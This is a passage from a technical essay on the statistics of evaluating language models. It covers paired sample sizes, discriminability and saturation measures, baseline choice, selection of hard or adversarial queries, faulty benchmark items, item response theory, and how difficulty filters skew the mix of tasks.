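These figures assume that each model answers its own set of queries. In practice all models answer the same ones, and two models often lose on the same queries. Comparing results query by query removes this shared variation. Suppose two models face the same baseline on 500 queries. They both win or both lose on 400 of them, the first model alone wins on 60, and the second alone wins on 40. The first leads by 20 queries, or 4 points. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to win each of the 100 split queries, and the lead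 would have a standard deviation of 10 queries. A lead of 20 is therefore just significant at the usual 95% level, whereas independent samples would require a lead of 6.2 points.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

σ² = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

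Here p and q are the two models' success rates, σ² is the variance of the query-by-query difference, and ρ is the correlation between their results. For two models with similar scores, pairing divides the required number of queries by about 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2.5 in the example above. For 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, tested on questions with right and wrong answers, Kotawala found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15. With open-ended requests, the judge's inconsistency would probably weaken the correlation and make the reduction smaller.

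This formula is easy to misuse. Three of the five calculation tools that Kotawala tried give a sample size that allows for the variance of only one of the two models. Anyone who multiplies that sample size by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gets half the correct number. For example, telling 65% from 60% with a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 shared queries, but this calculation gives 515.

Even very large tests can fail to separate models ranked next to each other. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in its top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% probability. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of results within a subject to be correlated. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The p-value, the probability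 of a gap at least this large if the models were equal, was 0.049 by one method and 0.054 by another, so only the first fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05. HellaSwag would need to be about twice as large to detect such a gap reliably. A chat benchmark of 500 queries is far too small to resolve differences of this size.

A developer can also reduce noise without adding queries, by averaging several answers to each one. A model asked the same question twice may give a good answer and then a bad one, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this randomness typically matters more than the choice of questions. If random answering contributes a standard error of 2 points and the choice of questions contributes 1, the total is √(4 + 1), or 2.2 points. With ten answers to each question, the total falls to √(0.4 + 1), or 1.2 points, but the developer has to pay for ten times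 as many answers and judgements.

### Measures of spread

Some researchers measure separability only by how far apart the scores are. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically searches for topics on which models do badly and differ from one another. Its measure is the mean absolute deviation of accuracies, the average distance between a model's score and the mean. Scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have a mean of 75 and a deviation of 10. Scores of 50, 90, 90 and 90 have a mean of 80 and a higher deviation, 15, even though three of the four models are tied. The calculation also leaves out the number of questions, so a benchmark with ten questions can score as high as one with ten thousand.

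*AutoBencher* combines this measure with difficulty (the error rate of the best model) and novelty, which is higher when a dataset ranks models in an order that earlier benchmarks would not predict. Novelty conflicts with the goal of matching Arena's rankings, because a test that reproduces Arena's order exactly adds nothing about which model is better. A different order may reflect a real weakness or may be wrong.

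Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a discriminability score:

D = (σ / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the models' scores. They regard values above 0.4 as good and those below 0.2 as minimal. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on one test and 70%, 80% and 90% on another of the same length. The gaps are identical, and so is the sampling error, since a score of 10% is exactly as noisy as one of 90%. But the first test gets 0.41 and the second 0.10, because the formula divides by the mean. If the second test's developers counted wrong answers instead of right ones, its score would also be 0.41.

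The published scores show the same bias towards hard tests. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, models ranged from 11% to 32%, and the benchmark's discriminability was 0.31. On MATH-500, models ranged more widely, from 49% to 87%, but discriminability was only 0.16. The developer of a chat benchmark scored by win rate could raise its discriminability just by choosing a stronger baseline, which lowers the mean win rate. The 2-point threshold is also too low for small tests. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a discriminability of 0.74. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so any difference between two models passes the threshold, even though the standard error for a model near 50% is about 9 points.

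### Consistent ordering and smaller test sets

Qian and colleagues also compared models on individual questions. Within a family of similarly trained models, a larger model should usually do better than a smaller one, so they counted how often the larger model failed a question that the smaller one answered correctly. The score for consistent ordering is e^(−12r), where r is the share of comparisons with such a reversal, so a 5% share gives a score of 0.55. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks, none of them a general chat benchmark.

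They concluded that high discriminability and consistent ordering rarely go together, but their results give only weak support for a trade-off between the two. ARC, a set of school science questions, scored 0.87 for ordering but 0.11 for discriminability, and MMLU-Pro scored 0.36 and 0.40. AIME 2024 scored high on both, with 0.85 and 0.74. Only three benchmarks, all in mathematics, were clearly above the 0.4 threshold for discriminability, and all three also passed the 0.6 threshold for ordering. Across the 15 benchmarks, the two scores have a slight positive correlation of about 0.2.

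The ordering score is also difficult to interpret when a benchmark is very hard or very easy. A reversal requires the smaller model to succeed and the larger one to fail. If small models solve almost nothing, as on AIME, or large models solve almost everything, as on ARC, there can be few reversals regardless of the questions' quality.

The researchers then used both scores to select about 35% of the questions. The Kendall correlation between the model rankings on the reduced and full sets was 0.93, barely better than the 0.91 ± 0.04 from a random selection of the same size. Selecting by score improved discriminability more clearly (0.47 against 0.34), as well as how consistently repeated samples ranked the models (0.69 against 0.59). Selecting the questions that most models failed did worse than random selection on both discriminability (0.26) and correlation (0.79).

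Part of the improvement is circular, because removing questions on which small models beat large ones guarantees that large models will look better. It is reassuring that three models not used in the selection moved by an average of only one place in a ranking of 14, but they came from a family closely related to one already used. The reduced sets also leave less room for improvement. Qwen3 32B scored 63.5% on the full mathematics benchmarks and 97.1% on the selected questions, so a better model could gain at most 2.9 points.

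### An outdated baseline

In pairwise evaluation, a ceiling effect can arise even when the queries are difficult, because win rates can't exceed 100% and bunch together as models pull away from the baseline. On Arena's scale, a model rated 300 points above the baseline wins 84.9% of the time and one rated 350 points above it wins 88.2%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Against a baseline as strong as the weaker model, they would win 50% and 57.1%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. If both models were rated another 300 points above the original baseline, the gap would be only 0.7 percentage points. Arena-Hard-Auto's top scores were already somewhat compressed in 2024, since its highest win rate of 79.3% corresponds to a rating about 233 points above the baseline.

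Sampling error also shrinks near the ceiling, but not enough to make up for the smaller gap between scores. With independent results, the 50-point difference takes about 800 queries to reach significance against the old baseline and about 370 against the newer one. Comparing the two models directly takes only about 180, because the weaker model is then the baseline and its score is fixed at 50%, with no sampling error.

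In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of baseline, or anchor, on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a later version with 750 queries. They used each of 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting ranking with one based on every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. It was 0.818 with o3, the strongest model, and 0.827 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. Against Arena's human ranking, o3 was again the worst baseline, with a correlation of 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best.

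When o3 was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 queries, so those queries gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a query informative about two models if the judge's verdicts on them differ. On average, 45% of queries were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% for the best baseline, o3 Mini. Detecting that one model does better on 55% of the informative queries requires 617 of them, or between 1,012 and 1,372 queries in total, depending on the baseline, which is more than the benchmark's 750. Using the judge's full scale instead of just wins, ties and losses reduced the number of queries needed with an average baseline from 1,143 to 930.

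They recommend using a baseline from the middle of the ranking, or comparing models directly when there are only two or three. The baseline won't stay in the middle as newer models arrive, so the maintainers will have to replace it. Harder queries and finer grading can also reduce ceiling effects.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

A benchmark can saturate well below the top of its scale. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, and a new kind of model may bring the differences back. They studied 60 text benchmarks using the index

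S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 if the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. Because the researchers take the best observed score as the ceiling, the formula omits the second condition, and a high index can indicate either saturation or stagnation.

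They found high or very high saturation, an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That number depends heavily on the √n in the formula. An ordinary standard error divides by n itself, whereas the index treats 500 questions as if there were only 22. With 500 questions and top scores of 90% and 88%, the index is about 0.96 by default and 0.36 with the full count. Recalculating the study's five worked examples gives:

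| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Default index | Index with full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues classify LiveCodeBench as highly saturated by default, but with the full count its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. When they used the full count in a sensitivity check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

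The study discounts test size so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Another argument for some discount is that faulty questions and differences in prompt format cause errors that a larger test doesn't remove, but the square root isn't an estimate of those errors. The bands also don't match the study's significance test. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of 0.02, so the top models on a benchmark in the "low" band, which runs from 0.01 to 0.3, may not differ significantly.

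The share of benchmarks with a high saturation index was 42.9% among those released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula always gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%, so the study could have missed even a large benefit from secrecy. The comparison by answer format had more data, with 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 closed ones, and also showed no meaningful difference. But the open-ended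 group includes MATH-500, where the model writes out a solution that has one correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about requests for advice or a letter, where a judge has to choose between two acceptable answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated for years.

LiveBench is the most saturated of the five worked examples by either calculation, even though its maintainers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data. Its top models scored only about 79%, well below the maximum, but the gap between first and fifth was smaller than one standard error even with the full count. New questions can stop models from repeating answers they have already seen, but they won't separate models that handle the new questions equally well.

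## Choosing difficult queries

Harder queries restore a benchmark's ability to separate models only if strong models do better on them than weak ones. This property is called discrimination, and measuring it requires answers from many models. Developers often rely on signs that are easier to check, choosing queries that look demanding or that available models get wrong, but neither sign guarantees that a query will help rank models.

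### Demanding, failed and discriminating queries

*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) presents ten real prompts and labels each against seven criteria of hardness, such as complexity and domain knowledge. One prompt asks for the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole number line, with a detailed explanation. It meets six criteria, but any current model should manage it because the derivation is in many textbooks. Another prompt asks for ten sentences that end with the word "apple" and meets only three criteria. Although it looks trivial, a weak model may fail because it writes one word at a time and has to make every sentence lead to the right ending.

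Every model can also fail an easy query if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. One Arena user asked who was president of the US in 1975, a query that meets four criteria. If the key said Richard Nixon, who resigned in 1974, every model that correctly answered Gerald Ford would fail. The table shows the real number of criteria each prompt meets, but the results for five strong and five weak models are invented. Discrimination here is the share of strong models that succeed minus the share of weak models that succeed.

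| Query | Criteria met | Strong models that succeed | Weak models that succeed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral of e^(−x²) | 6 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| President in 1975, with a wrong key | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Ten sentences ending in "apple" | 3 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |

A developer who chose queries that look difficult would keep the integral, and one who chose queries that models fail would keep the question about the president. Both would probably drop the sentences about apples, even though that is the only query of the three that helps to rank these models.

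Some items that every model fails are sound but too hard for now, and they will start to discriminate between models once one model solves them. Discrimination can also be negative. For example, if two weak models shared the mistake about Nixon, the faulty item would rank them above the strong ones.

### How BenchBuilder selects queries

BenchBuilder, the pipeline Li and colleagues used to build Arena-Hard-Auto, selects queries that seem demanding without measuring how well any model answers them.

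The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They then embedded the remaining prompts, reduced the dimensionality of the embeddings, and grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics. A language model named each topic.

GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt against seven criteria. The shares below come from a separate sample of 75,000 Arena prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled.

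| Criterion | What the annotator asks | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world application | Does it relate to practical use? | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | Does it test knowledge of a particular field? | 63.4% |
| Specificity | Does it ask for a well-defined output? | 57.3% |
| Technical accuracy | Must the answer be precise and correct? | 39.0% |
| Complexity | Does it have several parts or levels? | 35.0% |
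| Problem-solving | Must the model analyse a problem and devise a solution? | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Does it need an original approach? | 26.1% |

A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets. BenchBuilder discards prompts that score below 6, as well as whole topics whose prompts average below 5. Greetings average 2.7, questions about US presidents 3.2, physics problems 5.0 and image-processing tasks 5.5, so BenchBuilder would discard even a hard question about a president. (LMSYS's earlier description, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, gives the topic threshold as 6.) More than 500 topics survived. Li and colleagues picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. They also made sure the final set had no personal information or offensive content.

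The average prompt in the labelled sample meets about 3.4 criteria. Only 17.9% reach the threshold of six, and 0.2% meet all seven, so nearly every prompt that passes misses exactly one. In all four published examples with a score of 6, the missing criterion is creativity. The score also gives every criterion the same weight, so a textbook integral can qualify as a hard query.

Li and colleagues estimate that scoring 200,000 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo costs about $500, assuming 250 tokens (pieces of words) per prompt at $10 per million tokens. With Llama 3 70B, an open model, the estimate falls to $45. Both figures look low, because the annotator's instructions alone run to about 300 words, which is more than 250 tokens, and the annotator also has to explain each decision. Even if the true cost is several times higher, it is far less than the cost of producing GPQA, a set of about 500 expert-written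 multiple-choice questions, which was more than $120,000.

To check GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the researchers compared them on 200 prompts with the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they treated as the truth. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the vote 85.6% of the time. This shows that another strong model would apply the criteria in much the same way, but not that people would, or that prompts meeting the criteria are hard for models. Small labeling errors also add up, because a prompt must score at least 6 to be selected. If 85.6% is the accuracy on each criterion and the errors are independent, a prompt that truly meets six criteria will reach that score only 45% of the time, and one that truly meets five will reach it about 13% of the time. The pipeline can lose many good prompts and still have enough, because it has 200,000 to choose from.

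### Tests of the quality score

Li and colleagues first tested whether a prompt's score predicts the performance gap between two models. They drew 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of three pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. In all three pairs, the stronger model's win rate tended to rise with the score. This is good evidence of a trend, but 50 prompts per score are too few to show reliably how large it is.

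They then applied the pipeline to 150,000 queries from WildChat. It found 185 good topics with more than 4,500 prompts, and they took two prompts from each of the best 125 topics to build a new benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto. The benchmark separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat. Its agreement with confidence, which also takes account of Arena's ranking, was 88.6%, compared with 36.4% for the random prompts. The cheaper annotator, Llama 3 70B, worked almost as well. In a test on ten models, the benchmark it selected from Arena's prompts separated 84.4% of pairs, compared with 88.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto and less than 70% for two random sets.

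Random prompts reproduce Arena's ranking surprisingly badly, given that Arena's own votes come from prompts with little filtering. The LLM judge may be one reason. Answers to a query like "hello" hardly differ in substance, so the judge's preferences in length and tone decide the result, and voters' preferences may differ. BenchBuilder may therefore help partly by removing queries that an LLM judges badly. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the quality filter and the even spread over topics, because the random sets lacked both.

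Human votes offer some support for selecting prompts by difficulty criteria, without relying on an LLM judge. Li, Chiang and Dunlap used Llama 3 70B to label more than a million Arena prompts and recalculated the ranking from the roughly 20% that met at least six criteria. Llama 3 8B had performed about as well as the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts as a whole, but it dropped significantly in the ranking on the hard ones. The criteria had therefore selected prompts that revealed a difference between the two models.

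### Keeping the queries that models fail

Selecting by failure is more direct. The developer runs one or more models on a large pool and keeps the items with the lowest scores. OpenAI's HealthBench Hard is a prominent example of a test built around failures. The full HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a list of criteria for judging the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the Hard subset as 1,000 especially difficult cases where most models still fail. OpenAI has published the scores of seven models on both sets:

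| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |

The Hard subset leaves more room for better models, since o3 scores about half as much on it as on the full set. It helps less with telling models apart. The order of the models is the same, and the range from best to worst grows only from 27.8 to 31.6 points. With a fifth as many conversations, the standard errors are about 2.2 times as large, assuming that scores vary as much between conversations in both sets. Of the six gaps between neighbours in the table, only the one between gpt-oss-20b and o1 grows by a larger factor, from 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the other five are harder to detect on the Hard subset. GPT-4o also scores at the bottom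 of the scale, so the subset can't distinguish it from weaker models.

Scores on hard subsets can also depend more on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way to build medical models, regraded gpt-oss-120b with two other language models. Gemma 4 31B gave it 6.9 points more than OpenAI had on the full set and 11.6 more on the Hard subset. With Qwen3 30B, the differences were 16.3 and 27.4 points. A lenient grader can add more points where scores are low. If conversations were chosen for the subset using the original grader's scores, some will also be there because that grader was unusually harsh on them.

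As models improve, selecting only the questions they fail leaves fewer items. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 615 questions. All three scored 70% or less on only 43 of them. None of the models got full credit on 521 of the 8,369 grading criteria, or 6.2%. These criteria may describe what a better model would do, or they may be mistakes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

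### Faulty items among the failures

A small share of faulty items can become a large share of the failures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items are faulty, so that any answer counts as a failure, and that a model fails 5% of the other 970. It fails 30 + 48.5 = 78.5 items on average, and 30/78.5, or 38%, of them are faulty. In general, if f is the share of faulty items and e is the model's error rate on sound ones, the faulty share of its failures is

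f / (f + (1 − f)e)

The faulty share of a model's failures grows as models improve. It is 13% when the model's error rate is 20%, and 76% when the error rate is 1%. A developer who keeps only the queries that a very good model fails will mostly collect mistakes in the benchmark.

Requiring several models to fail an item raises the share of faulty items further. If two models each fail 5% of the sound items, and their failures are independent, both will fail only about 2.4 sound items, so the 30 faulty ones will make up 93% of their shared failures. Real models often fail the same items, so the true share would lie between 38% and 93%.

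*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Physicists examined 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed only eight of these failures to the model. In four cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its reference answer was defective. Those 86 are 43% of the 202 physics questions, so this benchmark was far more defective than the one in the example.

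Some of the defects are hard to see. One question from the physics benchmark CritPt asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model to three decimal places. It sets the interaction strength to 1 but doesn't specify which of two standard conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The question might well score highly on BenchBuilder's criteria because it looks demanding and precise, but it has no unique answer. The expert repair was to write out the missing formula.

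Grading errors also cause failures. On PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18, but the automatic grader compared the expressions symbol by symbol and gave no credit.

These questions have one right answer, whereas chat benchmarks mostly use checklists or pairwise comparisons. With a faulty checklist, as with a faulty answer key, good answers lose marks. In a pairwise comparison, an unanswerable query is more likely to produce a tie or an arbitrary winner than a failure for every model. Such queries add noise, and a developer who selects queries by low scores may miss them.

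### The objection to adversarial selection

Adversarial filtering means selecting test items because a particular model, the adversary, fails them. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that such items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main objections were that filtering removes from the test skills the adversary has already mastered, even when those skills are essential to the task, and that it rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better", because the test contains only the adversary's mistakes.

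Suppose model A fails 100 of 1,000 items, and a developer keeps those 100 as a hard test. Model B, an improved version of A, fails 80 of the original items, including 70 that A failed. Model C comes from another company and is worse than both. It fails 150 of the original items, at the same rate among those A passed as among those A failed.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Score on A's 100 failures |
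|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 92% | 30% |
| C | 85% | 85% |

The filtered test ranks C, the worst model, first by a wide margin because it includes nearly all of B's mistakes but only 15 of C's 150. A developer could exploit this by training a model to make different mistakes from the adversary's without making fewer of them.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) tested how serious the problem is. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary on four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. In each round, they used simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the adversary's internal representation of the text, and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the filtered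 datasets.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Part of this change was noise, because scores that all lie between 35% and 45% are easy to reorder. But the tests were also biased against the model used as the adversary. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, models generally dropped several places on the test they had helped create, and none rose.

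Agreement among the five people who labelled each sentence pair was also lower in the filtered sets, especially after filtering with strong adversaries. The examples on which they disagreed may be truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, so the results of comparing models on them may depend on the least reliable labels.

Phang and colleagues nevertheless considered the method viable if researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score. They suggested combining several adversaries to spread the bias over more models, but acknowledged that the filter would still favour examples on which people disagree.

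Cost is another reason to keep selecting hard items. Bowman and Dahl accept that benchmarks must become much harder, much larger, or both. They note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A hundredfold increase in the number of queries in Arena-Hard-Auto would raise the price of testing one model from about $20 to $2,000.

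BenchBuilder avoids the worst of this problem by selecting queries that look difficult, so the test isn't filled with the mistakes of an adversary model. LMSYS concedes that the language models used to select the prompts could still introduce bias. Bowman and Dahl's criticism that a test can lose skills this way also applies to BenchBuilder, because it removes easy queries whether or not users depend on them.

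### Fresh attempts, held-out models and human checks

A model used to select difficult queries scores lower on them than it should, for two reasons that need different remedies. One is bad luck on the attempts used for selection. Suppose a model has an even chance of success on each of 200 queries. It will fail about 100, and if the benchmark keeps only those, its recorded score on them is zero. If it tries them again, it will succeed on about 50. A developer can remove this part of the bias by selecting queries with one set of attempts and scoring the model on another, as Ansari and colleagues did.

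The other reason is that the selected items concentrate on the model's own weak points. If it always confuses two drug names, it will confuse them again on a second attempt, and later versions of the model may inherit the same error. A developer can measure this effect by using some models for selection and ranking others that played no part in it. In the example above, a fair comparison would leave out A, and also B, because B shares most of A's mistakes. Held-out models should therefore come from different developers and not have been trained on the selecting models' answers.

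Using models from several companies to select items also helps, as long as the developer keeps items that many of the models fail. Requiring all of them to fail would bring back the problem of faulty items.

Human reviewers can remove those items with reasonable effort. In the earlier example, they would have to check about 79 failures instead of 1,000 items. If they caught 27 of the 30 faulty items and kept all the sound ones, the faulty share would fall from 38% to about 6%. Statistics can reduce the work further. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged items whose pattern of right and wrong answers didn't fit the models' overall scores, such as a question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts who reviewed the flagged items found that up to 84% were faulty.

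Checking only one model's failures can create the opposite bias, in that model's favour. Before the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same in physics, 47.3% and 47.0%. After the faulty questions were removed, they scored 78.7% and 75.7%. The auditors had looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so a faulty question that only Fable 5 failed stayed in and continued to count against it. The new gap is only three or four questions out of 116 and could easily be chance, but the method does favour GPT-5.6 Sol. A fairer audit would check failures from every model, along with a random sample of the questions they passed.

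### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, estimates difficulty and discrimination separately. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used a common version with two numbers per item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with the item in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and the discrimination a controls how quickly that chance rises as ability increases beyond the difficulty.

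Two items can both have a difficulty of 2 but differ in a, which might be 2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Models with abilities of 1 and 3 would then succeed on the first item 12% and 88% of the time, and on the second 43% and 57% of the time. The first item therefore separates the models far better. A program estimates all these numbers together by finding values that fit a large table of which models got which items right.

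The usefulness of an item for measuring a particular model is its Fisher information:

I = a² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

For a model of ability 2, the first item has an information of 1 and the second 0.02. For a model of ability 5, the first item's information falls to 0.01, because the model almost always gets it right. So no item is best for every model, and a set that was ideal for last year's models may measure this year's poorly.

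Hofmann and colleagues took advantage of this by choosing items separately for each model. Their program gives the model the item that is most informative at its estimated ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. They estimated the items' properties from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested the method on six other models at dozens of stages during their training.

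One test was whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measured the same ability. With 100 items chosen at random and scored by simple accuracy, the two ranks differed by 16.9 places on average. The new method reduced this to 8.7. Most of the gain came from the scoring, since random items scored with item response theory already reached 10.6. The choice of items mattered more for noise. A measure of how much scores fluctuated between training stages fell from 17.8 to 6.1 when the program chose the items. The method also did better than picking the hardest items. With the same number of items as a published hard version of MMLU (1,848 questions), it reduced the difference between ranks from 14.5 to 8.3 places.

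The method also avoids most faulty items, whereas selection by failure collects them. A wrong answer key usually gives an item low discrimination, and the a² in the formula makes the program very unlikely to choose such an item. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in sets of 100 MMLU questions chosen at random, and 0.01 in sets of the same size chosen by the program.

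The difficulty estimates depend on the models used to produce them. Items that none of the 102 models could solve all get the same maximum difficulty, even though some may be harder than others. A new model that is better than all 102 will quickly reach these items, and the program will have no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models. Because the program chooses different items for each model, comparisons between two models are also somewhat less precise than if both answered the same queries.

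Their experiments used questions with right and wrong answers, and none of the six models had yet been trained for conversation. A chat benchmark could count a win over the baseline model as a correct answer, but the formula allows only two outcomes, so ties and slight preferences would need further work. An item's difficulty would also depend on how well the baseline had answered it, so the maintainers would have to re-estimate the difficulty of every item whenever they replaced the baseline.

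## When removing easy queries narrows coverage

Filtering queries by difficulty also changes the mix of tasks, because some kinds of query are more likely to pass the filter than others. Requests for code, for example, tend to look more demanding than requests for a short email.

### How a filter can change the winner

Suppose an assistant's traffic is 20% coding, 50% writing and 30% requests for information. A difficulty filter keeps 40% of the coding queries, 5% of the writing queries and 10% of the requests for information. Of every 1,000 queries, it keeps 80 coding queries, 25 writing queries and 30 requests for information, 135 in total.

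| Kind of query | Share of traffic | Survival rate | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| Writing | 50% | 5% | 19% |
| Information | 30% | 10% | 22% |

A model that beats the baseline on 60% of coding queries and 45% of all others wins 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48% of comparisons on real traffic, but 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54% on the test. The model therefore ranks above the baseline on the test, although the baseline would give the better answer slightly more often on real traffic. A larger test filtered in the same way would have the same bias.

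This shift in task shares can change which of two real models scores higher. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) scores models separately on five groups of tasks, on a scale where a borderline answer gets 0 and a perfect one 100. In its September 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku beat Command R+ on coding by 37.0 to 28.4, but lost on information by 45.3 to 49.2 and on creative tasks, which include editing, by 42.9 to 52.6. If these scores are weighted by the traffic shares above, using the creative score for writing, Command R+ leads by 46.7 to 42.4. If they are weighted by the shares in the filtered test, Haiku leads by 39.9 to 37.5.

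### The task mixes of three benchmarks

Lin and colleagues also compared the tasks in existing benchmarks with those in their own, WildBench. By their count, coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto. More than half of AlpacaEval is information seeking, with only 6% coding and 3% mathematics, and over 20 of its 805 tasks ask for recipes. AlpacaEval's developers did not filter for difficulty, so its skew must come from the instruction collections they drew on.

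In Arena-Hard-Auto, much of the skew toward coding probably comes from the filter. Programming accounts for about 13% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log collected partly from Arena. If the Arena prompts behind the benchmark had the same share, a coding prompt would need to be about nine times as likely as any other to end up in the final set. This estimate is rough because the two counts use different categories and BenchBuilder samples evenly across topics rather than in proportion to their traffic.

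Li and colleagues, who built BenchBuilder, acknowledge that their seven criteria may miss some qualities of a good prompt, "potentially skewing towards prompts in technical domains". They also describe the selected prompts as mostly technical problem-solving. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs score highly on the criteria, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scores low. A flirty text may be quite hard to write, but it needs neither technical accuracy nor much specialist knowledge, so a request for one gets a low score.

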